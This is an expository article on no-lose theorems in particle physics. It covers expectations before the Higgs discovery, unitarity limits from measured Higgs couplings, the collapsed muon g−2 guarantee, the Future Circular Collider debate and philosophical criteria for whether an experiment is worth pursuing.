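Only 1,435 people replied, about one in ten, and those with strong views may have been more likely to answer. Mättig and Stöltzner did not aim for a representative sample. Theorists and experimentalists replied in about the right proportions, but doctoral students, who make up about a third of the LHC experiments, sent fewer than 5% of the replies. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to opinion in the whole field. Still, about 500 physicists thought the LHC would probably not find the particle, a few months before the first evidence for it.

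Some of these doubters probably expected a different Higgs boson rather than none. The question was about a single particle with exactly the properties the Standard Model gives it. Asked which theory would best explain any new physics at the LHC, about a third of respondents chose theories with several Higgs bosons, most often supersymmetry. Another 16% of theorists and 7% of experimentalists chose theories in which a new strong force gives the W its mass.

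Respondents agreed much more about the value of the experiment, with nearly 80% at least somewhat agreeing that LHC results would be very important for understanding the origin of mass. Mättig and Stöltzner's project also included interviews with nine LHC physicists that spring. Most considered the search a decisive test of the Standard Model whether or not the particle appeared. One experimentalist called the Higgs boson ad hoc and said, "If the Higgs is not there, it will not surprise me." Another expected to find it at 120 GeV.

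Physicists could agree on the test because the Higgs boson's mass was the only unknown. For any assumed mass, the Standard Model predicts how often the LHC should produce the particle and how it should decay, so experimenters could calculate how much data they needed to find or exclude it. Their simulations showed that they could cover the whole remaining mass range within two years.

At a dinner in Sweden in 2005, the theorist Frank Wilczek, who had won the Nobel Prize the year before, bet the experimentalist Janet Conrad at odds of 10 to 1 that the LHC would find the Higgs boson where theorists expected it. Wilczek stood to win 10 chocolate coins or lose 100, according to a *New York Times* essay (Corneliussen 2011). The bet was fair if Conrad had about a 9% chance of being right.

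Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for his warnings about advanced AI, predicted on an internet forum in November 2009 that the Higgs boson would not be found. He doubted that physicists understood enough to predict an undetected field responsible for mass. The forum post *Eliezer apparently wrong about higgs boson* recounts that he accepted a $25 bet at even odds on whether there would be five-standard-deviation evidence for the boson by 2014. The particle physicist who bet against him specified that the bet was off if the LHC never ran. Yudkowsky lost, though even odds were well within the range of opinion that the survey later found among physicists.

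### From the first exclusions to July 2012

ATLAS and CMS first ruled out a Standard Model Higgs boson with a mass between 200 and 600 GeV. At a CERN colloquium on 13 December 2011, both reported more events than expected around 126 GeV. A chance fluctuation of the background was still too likely for either to claim a discovery.

ATLAS and CMS announced the discovery on 4 July 2012. In the papers that followed, ATLAS reported a mass of 126.0 GeV with a significance of 5.9 standard deviations, and CMS reported 125.3 GeV with a significance of 5.0. Each mass had an error of about 0.6 GeV, so the two agreed. By convention, particle physicists claim a discovery at five standard deviations, which background alone would reach about once in 3.5 million attempts. According to MIT News, Conrad realised on the day of the announcement that she would have to pay.

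The clearest signals came from two rare decays. About 0.2% of Higgs bosons decay into two photons, and about 0.01% decay through a pair of Z bosons into four electrons or muons, according to CMS's *Combined measurements and interpretations of Higgs boson production and decay* (2026). In both cases the detectors measure every decay product accurately, so the events cluster around one mass and stand out from the background. A particle of 125 GeV is too light to produce two Z bosons of the normal 91 GeV each, but quantum theory allows the decay if at least one has a much lower mass than usual. More recently, ATLAS measured the Higgs mass as 125.11 ± 0.11 GeV, and CMS measured it as 125.08 ± 0.12 GeV.

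Opinion had already shifted by September 2012, when Mättig and Stöltzner's project sent a second questionnaire to the same list and received 903 replies, a response rate of 6%. Now 63% at least somewhat agreed that the LHC would confirm the simplest version of the Higgs theory, though only about a fifth fully agreed. Roughly 10% still expected the LHC to find an alternative mechanism. The figures for 2011 and 2012 are only roughly comparable because the project had changed the wording and could not tell whether the same people had answered.

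Theorists' preferences changed less than their expectations. In 2011, 19% preferred a new strong force as an extension of the Standard Model, regardless of what the LHC might find, compared with 14% in 2012.

### The discovery came before the guarantee applied

By July 2012 each experiment had collected about 10 fb⁻¹ of data at 7 and 8 TeV, well short of Chanowitz's "no-lose" luminosity of 150 fb⁻¹ at 14 TeV. Experimenters found the Higgs boson before their collider had met the condition for a guaranteed discovery, as had also happened with the W boson in 1983.

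The interviewees' decisive test was therefore narrower than the no-lose theorem. Excluding the Standard Model Higgs boson in 2012 would have refuted the theory in its simplest form, but the search for strong WW scattering would have taken several more years. The LHC came close to Chanowitz's condition only with its second run, from 2015 to 2018, which gave each experiment about 140 fb⁻¹ at 13 TeV.

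### What the discovery left to check

A new particle at 125 GeV stops the growth of WW scattering amplitudes only if it couples to W and Z bosons with the strength the Standard Model predicts. If it does, the amplitudes stay far below the unitarity limit. The largest J = 0 partial wave in the 1977 calculation is (3/2) × m_H²/(8πv²), which is about 0.015 for a mass of 125 GeV.

Espriu and Yencho (2012), in *Longitudinal WW scattering in light of the “Higgs boson” discovery*, warned against assuming that the matter was settled. By then the LHC had excluded a second Higgs boson with standard couplings and a mass between about 130 and 600 GeV, but a more weakly coupled particle might escape such a search. They also showed that the growth of WW scattering with energy can return even if the new boson has exactly the standard couplings, because a heavy, undiscovered sector could slightly alter the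 direct interactions among W and Z bosons. New short-lived particles should then appear in WW scattering, though their signals might be too faint to detect in the data of the time.

Experimenters can check the cancellation by measuring the Higgs boson's couplings and calculating WW scattering from them, or by observing the scattering of longitudinal W bosons directly. The first method is much further along.

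### The measured coupling to W and Z bosons

For κ, the coupling relative to the Standard Model's prediction, ATLAS's *Combination of Higgs boson measurements at √s = 13 TeV* (2026), which uses data from the second run, gives

κ = 1.002 +0.027/−0.026

with the same κ for the W and the Z, and another common factor for all quarks and leptons. When ATLAS fits the couplings separately, under one standard set of assumptions, κ is 1.00 ± 0.04 for the W and 0.98 ± 0.05 for the Z. CMS finds 1.05 +0.06/−0.05 for the W and 1.07 ± 0.06 for the Z. All of these agree with 1 to within little more than one standard deviation.

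ATLAS has also analysed the Higgs boson's decay into four leptons using 164 fb⁻¹ of newer data at 13.6 TeV. Combining this data with the earlier data improves the precision on κ from this decay by about 40%, according to *Measurements of the Higgs boson production, fiducial and differential cross-sections* (2026).

These values depend on an assumption about undetected decays. The LHC experiments measure rates, which depend on how often collisions produce a Higgs boson and what share of Higgs bosons decay in the way being measured. If every coupling were 5% stronger than the Standard Model predicts, the LHC would produce about 10% more Higgs bosons. But if about 9% of all Higgs bosons decayed into something the experiments do not detect, every measured rate would still match the Standard Model.

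The ATLAS figure of 1.002 excludes this possibility by assumption. One way to avoid the assumption is to include collisions that produce a Higgs boson far from its usual mass, because their rate does not depend on how fast an ordinary Higgs boson decays. Using these collisions and direct searches for invisible decays, ATLAS gets κ = 0.99 +0.09/−0.05, which is less precise but still compatible with 1. Up to 12% of decays could then be invisible, and up to 32% could produce visible particles that no analysis in the combination looks for.

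### The remaining unitarity limit

If κ is not exactly 1, a fraction 1 − κ² of the original growth remains. Well above the Higgs mass, the J = 0 wave that gave the 1977 energy limit becomes, in size,

a₀ ≈ |1 − κ²| × s/(16πv²)

Setting this equal to 1/2, the stricter of the two unitarity criteria, gives the collision energy at which perturbation theory fails:

E = √(8π) v / √|1 − κ²| ≈ 1.2 TeV / √|1 − κ²|

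With no Higgs boson, κ is 0 and the formula gives the old limit. For κ = 0.95, 1 − κ² is 0.0975, its square root is 0.31, and the limit is about 4 TeV. The table also gives results for the looser criterion, which allows a₀ to reach 1.

| κ | Share of the growth that remains | Limit, a₀ = 1/2 | Limit, a₀ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.2 TeV | 1.7 TeV |
| 0.80 | 36% | 2.1 TeV | 2.9 TeV |
| 0.90 | 19% | 2.8 TeV | 4.0 TeV |
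| 0.95 | 9.8% | 3.9 TeV | 5.6 TeV |
| 0.98 | 4.0% | 6.2 TeV | 8.8 TeV |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 8.7 TeV | 12 TeV |
| 1 | 0 | none | none |

Abu-Ajamieh, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Higgs Coupling Measurements and the Scale of New Physics*, develop this reasoning for all the main Higgs couplings. They argue that, with the particles now known, only the Standard Model remains consistent up to very high energies. Any confirmed deviation would therefore require either new light particles or new interactions, and unitarity would set an upper limit on their energy, as it did for the Higgs boson in 1977. They put the precision of the measured couplings at about 20% at the time, so deviations not yet ruled out could imply a limit as low as 2 TeV.

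The argument does not currently guarantee a limit, because the measured κ is compatible with 1, and at exactly 1 there is none. The data only constrain how low the limit could be. The range within two standard deviations of ATLAS's main value is 0.95 to about 1.06, and its ends correspond to limits of about 3.9 and 3.6 TeV. If a small deviation in κ is the only flaw in the cancellation, W bosons will not start to scatter strongly much below 4 TeV.

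Better measurements raise this figure slowly, because the limit varies as the inverse square root of the deviation. If experimenters halved the error on κ and the value stayed at 1, the lower end of the range would move to about 0.974 and the corresponding limit would rise to about 5.4 TeV.

As in 1977, new particles could be much lighter than the limit. *Electroweak corrections to doubly polarised WZ scattering at the LHC* (Denner, Franken and colleagues, 2025) gives a calculated example with a second Higgs-like particle at 2 TeV that takes over a small share of the coupling. The known Higgs boson then has a κ of about 0.976, one standard deviation below ATLAS's value. The formula gives a limit of 5.6 TeV, but the second particle completes the cancellation at its own mass. Below 2 TeV, the rate for producing two longitudinal bosons falls more slowly with energy than in the Standard Model,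 while the rates for other polarisations hardly change.

Additional neutral Higgs bosons can only make up a shortfall in the coupling, so a value of κ above 1, which CMS's results slightly favour, would need a different remedy.

### Looser limits from pairs of Higgs bosons

Two W bosons can also collide and produce two Higgs bosons. The growth in this reaction depends on a second coupling, which joins two Higgs bosons to two W or Z bosons at a point. If κ₂V is its strength relative to the Standard Model, the amplitude keeps a growing part of size |κ₂V − κ²| s/v². For the combination of W and Z pairs that scatters most, the J = 0 wave is √3/(32π) times this, and it reaches 1/2 at

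E ≈ 1.3 TeV / √|κ₂V − κ²|

Higgs boson pairs are produced so rarely that experimenters have not yet observed them, but they can limit the rate. *Combination of ATLAS and CMS searches for Higgs boson pair production* (2026) puts κ₂V between 0.73 and 1.3 at 95% confidence if all other couplings are standard. If κ₂V were 1.3, perturbation theory would fail at about 2.4 TeV. This part of the cancellation is therefore much less certain than the part that depends on κ alone.

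The same searches constrain the force between Higgs bosons, but they show only that the coupling among three Higgs bosons lies between −0.71 and 6.1 times its predicted value. A deviation from that prediction would disrupt reactions in which three longitudinal bosons collide and three come out. Abu-Ajamieh and colleagues put the energy limit at 14 TeV divided by the square root of the fractional deviation, or about 6 TeV at the upper end of the allowed range.

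### Longitudinal W bosons in the data

Experimenters observe the scattering directly using pairs of W bosons with the same charge, one of the channels in Chanowitz's plan. The quarks that emitted the W bosons continue close to the beam directions and produce two sprays of particles, called jets. Experimenters look for events in which each W decays to an electron or a muon and an unseen neutrino. Ordinary collisions rarely produce two energetic electrons or muons of the same charge, so the background is small.

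ATLAS and CMS have observed this reaction, but most of the W bosons in it are transverse, meaning polarised across their direction of motion. The Standard Model predicts that both W bosons are longitudinal in only about 10% of pairs, and that exactly one is longitudinal in another 30%. Experimenters have to estimate these proportions from the average angles and energies of the leptons and jets over many events, because no detector can measure the polarisation of an individual W.

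ATLAS did this in *Evidence for longitudinally polarized W bosons in the electroweak production* (2025), with 475 selected events from 140 fb⁻¹ of data. They trained one neural network to separate genuine W pairs from the background and others to distinguish the polarisations. The results, in femtobarns, come from two separate fits:

| W bosons in the pair | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| At least one longitudinal | 1.18 ± 0.29 | 0.88 ± 0.30 |
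| Both transverse | 1.67 ± 0.40 | 2.49 ± 0.32 |
| Both longitudinal | 0.29 ± 0.07 | 0.01 ± 0.21 |

ATLAS measured a signal for at least one longitudinal W boson with a significance of 3.3 standard deviations, compared with an expected 4.0. Particle physicists call a result of this strength evidence, not an observation. An earlier CMS analysis reached 2.3 standard deviations.

The unitarity argument concerns pairs in which both bosons are longitudinal, and ATLAS found no significant sign of these. It set an upper limit of 0.45 fb on their rate at 95% confidence, which is about one and a half times the predicted rate. The measured central value is almost zero, but its uncertainty is so large that it lies only about 1.3 standard deviations below the prediction. At the predicted rate, the whole data set would contain about 40 such pairs, including those the detector misses.

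The result also depends on the choice of reference frame, because observers moving differently disagree about a W's direction of motion, and so about whether it is longitudinal. ATLAS's main analysis uses the frame in which the two W bosons have equal and opposite momentum. In the centre-of-mass frame of the colliding quarks, the significance falls to 2.5 standard deviations and the limit on doubly longitudinal pairs rises to 0.60 fb. The first frame is more sensitive to new physics in symmetry breaking, so it suits this purpose better, but the drop shows that a signal of this size is still fragile.

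W bosons can also scatter off Z bosons. These events have only one neutrino in the final state, so experimenters can reconstruct them more completely, but there are fewer of them and the background is larger. As of October 2025, according to Denner and colleagues, nobody had measured the polarisations in this reaction.

### What the upgraded LHC could add

CERN plans to start an upgraded LHC around 2030 that should give each experiment about 3,000 fb⁻¹, some 20 times the data behind the 2025 result. Statistical errors shrink as the square root of the amount of data, so ATLAS's statistical error on doubly longitudinal pairs would fall from 0.20 to about 0.04 fb. If the other errors stayed at about 0.05 fb in total, a signal at the predicted rate would reach about four standard deviations, short of the five conventionally required for an observation. A single experiment would need to reduce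 those other errors to reach five, while ATLAS and CMS might reach it by combining their results. This simple scaling ignores improvements in the analysis and the difficulty of picking out single events when many more protons collide at once.

Observing these pairs would not yet test the growth near 1 TeV. Denner and colleagues give an average combined mass of about 400 GeV for W and Z pairs produced by scattering at the LHC. Even without a Higgs boson, the J = 0 wave at that energy would be only about 0.05, a tenth of the stricter unitarity limit. To test directly whether the Higgs boson stops the growth, experimenters need enough longitudinal pairs at 1 TeV and above to measure how their rate changes with energy. Collisions that energetic are a small fraction of the total.

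## The search for new guarantees after 2012

The discovery of the Higgs boson left physicists without a no-lose theorem for their next collider. Wulzer writes that the discovery marks "the end of the age of guaranteed discoveries". Theorists have since looked for a replacement, and in 2021 the magnetism of the muon seemed to provide one.

### Why the guarantees ended

Wulzer's reason is based on units, as in Fermi's theory. The theorems about the top quark and the Higgs boson have the same origin, though it is harder to see. In each case, the known theory contained an interaction whose strength, like the Fermi constant, had units of one over energy squared. A deeper theory containing the new particle replaced that interaction and stopped the amplitudes from growing with energy. With the Higgs boson included, the electroweak and strong forces have no such interaction left, and none of their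 amplitudes grows as a power of the energy.

Amplitudes can still grow logarithmically, because the strengths of the forces change slowly with energy. Wulzer checked whether any of them becomes too large. Only one rises much, and it is still well below the limit at 10¹⁹ GeV. He also considered the stability of empty space. For the measured masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark, the Higgs field appears to have a second state of lower energy, into which our universe could eventually decay. The decay would probably take longer than the present age of the universe, so the theory is consistent with our existence. Very different measured masses could have produced another no-lose theorem.

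Gravity is the exception. Newton's constant has the same units as Fermi's constant, so gravitational amplitudes grow as E²/M_P², where M_P is the Planck scale, about 10¹⁹ GeV. Something new must therefore appear by roughly that energy. This argument is as good as the one about Fermi's theory, but nobody can build a collider powerful enough to test it. The most powerful collider in CERN's long-term plans would reach about 100 TeV, or 10⁵ GeV, a hundred trillion times too low. With the same magnets, a ring's energy is proportional to its circumference, so a ring that reached the Planck scale would be about 1,000 light years around.

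Physicists have evidence that the Standard Model is incomplete. Neutrinos have mass, for example, and galaxies contain dark matter. But this evidence sets no upper limit on the energy of the new physics, and Wulzer takes seriously the possibility that it lies at 10¹⁵ GeV or higher. Quigg said in 2016 that nobody had found an argument, from theory or from data, that points to a specific energy beyond 1 TeV. He also recalled that for nearly two decades the main case for a linear electron–positron collider had rested on a weaker kind of argument, that it would study the many light supersymmetric particles theorists expected. The LHC experiments found none, and that case, in Quigg's words, "vanished identically".

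### The muon theorem of 2021

A muon behaves like a tiny magnet. In the simplest quantum theory its strength, g, is exactly 2, and loop corrections raise it by about a tenth of a per cent. Physicists quote the correction as a_μ = (g − 2)/2, which is about 0.00117. Unknown particles in the loops would change the correction slightly, as the top quark changed the mass of the W.

By 2021 the measured value was higher than the predicted one by (2.79 ± 0.76) × 10⁻⁹, a gap of 3.7 standard deviations. Capdevilla, Curtin and colleagues (2021), in *A No-Lose Theorem for Discovering the New Physics of (g−2)μ*, asked how heavy the particles responsible could be. The largest contribution that new particles of mass M can make is roughly proportional to

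g_new m_μ v / M²

where m_μ is the muon's mass and g_new stands for the strength of the new interactions. Heavier particles need stronger interactions to produce the same gap. Unitarity limits how strong the interactions can be, and so how heavy the particles can be.

To avoid relying on any one model, Capdevilla and colleagues divided all possible explanations into two classes. In one, the new particles feel none of the known forces except gravity and interact with the muon directly. Their contribution is about a thousand times weaker, because it also contains the muon's small coupling to the Higgs field, and they cannot be heavier than 3 TeV. In the other class, some of the new particles feel the electroweak force. They can be much heavier, but at least one of them must be electrically charged and lighter than a limit that depends on what else one assumes:

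| Assumptions | Limit on the lightest new charged particle |
|---|---|
| Unitarity | 100 TeV |
| Unitarity and no new fine-tuning | 20 TeV |
| Unitarity, no new fine-tuning and minimal flavour violation | 9 TeV |

Without fine-tuning, in which large unrelated numbers happen to cancel, such heavy particles would make the Higgs boson and the muon far heavier than they are. Minimal flavour violation means that the new particles interact differently with electrons and muons only in the way the known particles already do. Experiments have shown that fewer than about one muon in 10¹² decays into an electron and a photon, and without some rule of this kind, the decay would generally be more common than that.

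The theorem assumes that the gap is real and relies on a series of experiments to find its cause. If the cause is particles that interact through none of the known forces, planned low-energy experiments should find those lighter than about 1 GeV. A 3 TeV muon collider with 1,000 fb⁻¹ of data would find those above about 10 GeV, and a much smaller 215 GeV muon collider could cover the masses in between. Only a muon collider can guarantee discovery above about 1 GeV, since these particles need not interact with electrons or quarks.

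If those searches fail, the new particles must interact through the electroweak force. A collider makes new charged particles in pairs, so it can reach masses only up to half its energy. The 9 TeV limit applies to a single set of new particles, and it rises as the sixth root of the number of sets. With ten sets it is about 13 TeV, and producing a pair of particles of that mass takes 26 TeV. A 30 TeV collider, the benchmark Capdevilla and colleagues chose, would therefore find every explanation with up to about ten sets that satisfies both extra assumptions.

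A muon collider might still find no new particles if one of those assumptions is wrong. But the interaction that changes the muon's magnetism would also make colliding muons turn into a Higgs boson and a photon more or less often than the Standard Model predicts. A 30 TeV collider could measure the difference, which would confirm the effect in a second way. Physicists would then know that the particles responsible have masses below about 100 TeV, and that nature is either fine-tuned or does not follow minimal flavour violation.

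Only the 100 TeV limit comes from unitarity. The 9 TeV limit, and therefore the guarantee of producing the particles at 30 TeV, depends on a judgement about which theories are reasonable. The theorem also had a less secure starting point than the one from 1977. Lee, Quigg and Thacker began with the W boson and its couplings, which later experiments confirmed, whereas Capdevilla and colleagues began with a small difference between a measurement and a very difficult calculation. They said explicitly that the theorem depended on this difference, and mentioned in a footnote that some calculations already showed no gap.

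### How the theorem lost its premise

The loops that contain quarks are hard to calculate because, at energies near the muon's mass, the strong force is too strong for perturbation theory. The 2021 prediction therefore relied on measured rates at which electrons and positrons annihilate into particles made of quarks. Other theorists computed the same contribution directly from the theory of the strong force, using a computer model that replaces space and time with a lattice of points. Some of their results agreed with the muon's measured magnetism but conflicted with the annihilation data.

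In June 2025, Fermilab's Muon g−2 experiment published its final result, *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025). The experiment measured a_μ to 127 parts per billion, an error of about 0.15 × 10⁻⁹. This is roughly a nineteenth of the supposed gap, so the measurement was easily precise enough to confirm it. The gap disappeared because the prediction changed. Aliberti and colleagues published an update in the same year that relies on lattice calculations for the main quark contribution, and the measurement now agrees with the Standard Model.

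The mass limits for charged particles are all inversely proportional to the square root of the gap. If the gap had shrunk to a quarter of its 2021 size, the 100 TeV limit would have become 200 TeV. A gap compatible with zero gives no limit.

*The U(1) Lμ−Lτ model meets the new (g−2)μ data* (2025) examines a proposed particle, similar to the Z boson, that interacts with muons and with their heavier relatives, tau particles. When theorists used this particle to explain the gap between the measured and predicted values of (g−2)μ, its mass had to be below 300 MeV. Now that there is no gap to explain, that limit no longer applies, and the particle could have a mass of 100 GeV or more, or not exist at all.

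The International Muon Collider Collaboration's *The Muon Collider* (2025) instead argues for a machine of about 10 TeV on the grounds that it would combine the reach of a proton collider with the precision of an electron–positron one. Such a machine could produce charged particles only with masses up to 5 TeV, so it would not have met the theorem's 30 TeV condition even if the gap had survived.

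### Guarantees that depend on a deviation in the Higgs couplings

Another group of theorems starts from the Higgs boson itself. If the boson's coupling κ to W and Z bosons differs from 1, a limit of 1.2 TeV/√|1 − κ²| applies. *A new Higgs effective field theory and the new no-lose theorem* (Kanemura and Nagai, 2021) describes this limit as the modern version of the 1977 argument. A confirmed shortfall of 0.5% in κ would put the limit at about 12 TeV, and one of 0.1% would put it at about 28 TeV.

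Kanemura and Nagai showed that a limit can exist even when κ is 1. Their argument concerns particles that get much of their mass from the Higgs field. As with the top quark, such particles affect low-energy measurements more, not less, when they are heavier. Let r be the fraction of the new particle's squared mass that comes from the Higgs field. For one new particle with no spin and a mass M, the coupling among three Higgs bosons, relative to the Standard Model, is approximately

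κ₃ = 1 + r³M⁴/(12π²v²m_H²)

If the particle's mass M is 500 GeV and comes entirely from the Higgs field, κ₃ is about 1.56. The particle lowers κ by only 0.4%, so the force between Higgs bosons is far more sensitive to it.

The limit on M comes from the stability of empty space. The new particle's loops change the energy of the Higgs field, and if the particle is too heavy, the field has its lowest energy at zero. The W boson would then have no mass from the Higgs field, contrary to what experimenters observe. For r = 1, Kanemura and Nagai's formula for this energy requires

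M⁴ < 16π²v²m_H²

which puts M below about 620 GeV. For smaller r the limit is higher, and for r = 0 it disappears. In this model κ₃ cannot be much above 3 for any r, which is about half the present experimental limit.

Unlike the 1977 theorem, these arguments cannot guide the choice of what to build until someone has measured a deviation. They could become useful if one collider measured the couplings and a later one searched below any limit that followed from those measurements.

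### The debate over the Future Circular Collider

CERN's plan for its next machines also has two stages. On 22 May 2026 the CERN Council, which represents the member states, voted unanimously to update the European Strategy for Particle Physics and named an electron–positron collider, the FCC-ee, as its preferred successor to the LHC. The collider would run in a new circular tunnel 91 km around. The Council did not approve construction, but asked CERN's management to work out how to pay for the machine so that the Council can decide by 2028, according to CERN (2026). A proton collider of about 100 TeV could later use the same tunnel. Riordan (2026), in *The Future Circular Collider is unduly risky*, puts the proton collider's start in the mid-2070s.

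The FCC-ee would be built for precision and would have a much lower energy than the LHC, at most about 350 GeV. CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026) gives the expected output over 15 years as 6 trillion Z bosons (about 350,000 times as many as the LEP experiments recorded), 240 million pairs of W bosons, 2.7 million Higgs bosons and 2 million pairs of top quarks. Physicists can be confident of these numbers because they already know the particles. They can promise much better measurements, but not that any will disagree with the Standard Model.

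Supporters therefore defend the project without guaranteeing a discovery. CERN's announcement refers to "outstanding discovery potential". In *Theory case for the Future Circular Collider* (2023), the theorist Tevong You suggests talking about exploration instead of discovery prospects, and compares colliders with telescopes. He also asks whether the failure to find an explanation for the Higgs boson's low mass could be a modern counterpart of the Michelson–Morley experiment. That 1887 experiment failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and the result later counted as evidence for relativity. Wulzer similarly argues that finding nothing can teach physicists as much as a discovery if it rules out an important idea.

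That is a good reason to do an experiment, but it applies to some null results much more than others. Michelson and Morley knew how large an effect to expect, whereas a theory of the Higgs mass often has adjustable constants. After a null result, its supporters can adjust them so that the theory predicts heavier new particles.

The physicist Florencia Canelli makes a bolder claim in *Particle physics faces its next great decision*, an opinion article published in Scientific American in July 2026. She writes that the absence of new particles at the LHC "has told us where to look", both at higher energies and in more precise measurements. This gives physicists little direction, because the absence of other new particles sets no upper limit on the energies to search, apart from the Planck scale. Excluding strong WW scattering would have directed the search below 1 TeV.

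Sabine Hossenfelder, a theoretical physicist and prominent critic of new colliders, objects that their supporters switch between two arguments. In her 2019 blog post *motte and bailey particle physics style*, she accepts that a larger collider would measure known particles more precisely and might happen to find something. But she thinks only progress on the foundations of physics, such as an explanation of dark matter, would justify the cost, and she sees no reason to expect that from the next collider.

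Her objection is stronger against the 100 TeV proton collider than against the FCC-ee. In 2016 Quigg, who favoured studying such a machine, also thought it too early to set out the scientific case for it, and he warned that the best energy might not be 100 TeV. The FCC-ee has a more definite task. If it confirmed a deviation of half a per cent in κ, new physics would have to lie below 12 TeV, and CERN expects the later proton collider to reach well beyond 10 TeV in collisions between the protons' constituents. The FCC-ee could therefore provide a no-lose theorem for the proton collider. Nobody knows how likely that is, and if κ equals 1 within the new errors, the proton collider will remain as speculative as it is now.

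Without a guarantee, it is also harder to argue for a collider of a particular size, as Chanowitz did for the Superconducting Super Collider. An electron–positron collider needs about 240 GeV to produce Higgs bosons together with Z bosons, and several machines cheaper than the FCC could reach that energy. Riordan believes that physicists badly need a collider that can do this but considers the FCC too great a financial and political risk. CERN hopes that non-member countries will pay a third of the FCC's cost, though they paid just under 12% of the LHC's material costs. One alternative, LEP3, would use the existing LHC tunnel and cost less than €5 billion. Two proposed linear colliders would cost roughly €10 billion each and could reach more than twice LEP3's energy.

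In October 2026 WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* put the price of the FCC at about €16 billion and reported that CERN faced difficult negotiations over it. Private donors have pledged $1 billion. If the full machine proves too expensive, the preferred fallback is a reduced FCC-ee. CERN Courier reported that this version might have two experiments instead of four, lower beam power, or no top-quark run. Each cut would mean less data or precision, but there is no known point at which a smaller machine would lose a guaranteed discovery.

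## What philosophers say a no-lose theorem needs

Supporters of the LHC could promise a discovery, but supporters of the Future Circular Collider have to defend it without such a promise. In *No-Lose Theorems and the Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, the philosopher Enno Fischer (2024), who is not the Fischer of the precision fits, analyses what made the LHC promise effective. He asks when an experiment is worth doing, which people have to decide before they know the result.

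### What an experiment can be expected to teach

Fischer starts from the expected gain in knowledge. For an experiment with two possible outcomes it is

expected gain = p₁G₁ + p₂G₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the outcomes, and G₁ and G₂ stand for how much physicists would learn from each. In the Higgs search, the first outcome is finding the boson and the second is ruling it out. The situation is no-lose if p₁ + p₂ is close to 1 and both gains are large.

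Suppose, for illustration, that finding the boson is worth 10 units of knowledge and ruling it out is worth 8. A physicist who gives the boson a 90% chance of existing expects a gain of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8. A sceptic who gives it a 30% chance expects 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 8 = 8.6. Although they disagree strongly about whether the boson exists, they nearly agree on the value of looking for it. If ruling it out were worth only 1 unit, their expected gains would be 9.1 and 3.7, and the sceptic might reasonably want to spend the money on something else.

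When the two probabilities add up to 1, the formula becomes G₂ + p₁(G₁ − G₂), so p₁, the chance of finding the boson, matters in proportion to the difference between the two gains. If the gains were equal, p₁ would not matter at all. But that would also be true of an experiment worth 1 unit either way, so a guarantee is valuable only if the smaller gain is large.

Gains of 10 and 1 roughly fit a collider too small to detect strong WW scattering. If such a collider found no light Higgs boson, physicists would learn little about what existed instead.

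Fischer explains in *Scientific Promise* (2026) that each probability also combines how likely the outcome is to be real with how likely the experiment is to detect it if it is. An experiment that isn't sensitive enough may give no answer. If there is a one-in-five chance of this, and physicists then learn nothing, the expected gains of 9.8 and 8.6 fall to about 7.8 and 6.9.

Fischer does not think anyone can calculate such gains for a real experiment. King (2025), in *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models*, argues that a similar formula does little to explain why particle physicists have changed their minds about which ideas to pursue, because it yields no numbers. That is a fair objection to using the formula to explain history, but to understand a guarantee, it is enough to see which disagreements affect the result.

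The two gains may also depend on the probabilities. Fischer notes that we often learn more from a surprising result than from an expected one, and that we learn little from ruling out something nobody believed in. A sceptic might therefore value the exclusion of the Higgs boson at 5 units instead of 8, which would lower the expected gain from 8.6 to 6.5. This is one reason Fischer says a no-lose theorem only partly separates an experiment's value from the chance of the hoped-for result.

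### Fischer's three conditions

Fischer's first condition is that experimenters can meet the win condition with reasonable effort. The win condition must also describe only what the experimenters do, such as the energy and number of collisions they produce. A theorem guaranteeing a discovery "if the collider produces a new particle" would be true of any collider and useless for planning one. But if the win condition is too weak, experimenters can meet it and still get an inconclusive result.

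Chanowitz's condition for the LHC, 150 fb⁻¹ at 14 TeV, meets this requirement well. Fischer's summary, that new insights were guaranteed once experiments reached 1 TeV, is too loose by his own standard, because it omits the amount of data and does not distinguish proton energy from W boson energy. The argument about gravity fails the requirement because experiments cannot reach the Planck scale.

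Second, the theorem's assumptions must be plausible. Physicists need independent reasons to believe them, because they have to decide whether to run the experiment before they have its results. They had such reasons for the Higgs theorem's assumptions about unitarity and the W and Z couplings. The muon theorem of 2021 relied on a gap between the measured and predicted values of the muon's magnetic moment, which later disappeared.

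Finally, every outcome must matter. Fischer illustrates this with OPERA, an experiment that appeared to find neutrinos travelling faster than light until its physicists traced the result to a faulty connection. They learned only about their own equipment, and if that counted as a gain, every experiment would be no-lose.

This third condition is the hardest to meet. A working detector will always either find a particle in the range it searches or exclude it there, so it is easy to list two outcomes whose probabilities add up to 1. For most hypothetical particles, though, exclusion leaves the theory unchanged and only slightly narrows the range of possible masses. Excluding the Higgs boson would have been different because unitarity required something else to take its place.

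Supersymmetry met the first condition, since the LHC could reach the masses at which many theorists expected to find the partner particles. They based this expectation on naturalness, the disputed principle that a theory should not need large unrelated numbers to cancel almost exactly. When the LHC found no partners, many physicists relaxed the principle instead of giving up the theory, so the null result was much less decisive than the original argument had implied.

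### What a guarantee can settle among physicists

A large experiment needs the cooperation of people who expect different results. Fischer argues that a no-lose theorem helps them agree. The Higgs search fits this argument well, because physicists in the 2011 survey disagreed widely about whether the boson existed but mostly agreed that the LHC's results would be important.

A theorem cannot settle disagreements about what is worth knowing. Some of the strongest critics of the Superconducting Super Collider were solid-state physicists, who saw their own field as underfunded. They could have accepted every step of the unitarity argument and still thought the money would do more good elsewhere.

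A guarantee also does not always make one experiment better than another. Suppose one experiment is certain to yield 5 units of knowledge, while a second costs the same and has a 10% chance of yielding 100 units. The second has twice the expected gain but a 90% chance of yielding nothing. Fischer does not say how much risk scientists should take, and thinks they have to decide case by case.

### Was the Higgs discovery a crucial experiment?

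Philosophers since Francis Bacon have discussed a similar idea, the crucial experiment, which decides between rival hypotheses. Fischer's example is Isaac Newton's experiment with two prisms. Newton spread sunlight into colours with one prism and let a narrow part of the spectrum pass through a hole to a second. If all the rays in sunlight were alike, the second prism would bend every colour by the same amount. But it bent some colours more than others, so sunlight had to be a mixture of different rays. In the ideal case, such an experiment cannot lose, because refuting one hypothesis confirms the other.

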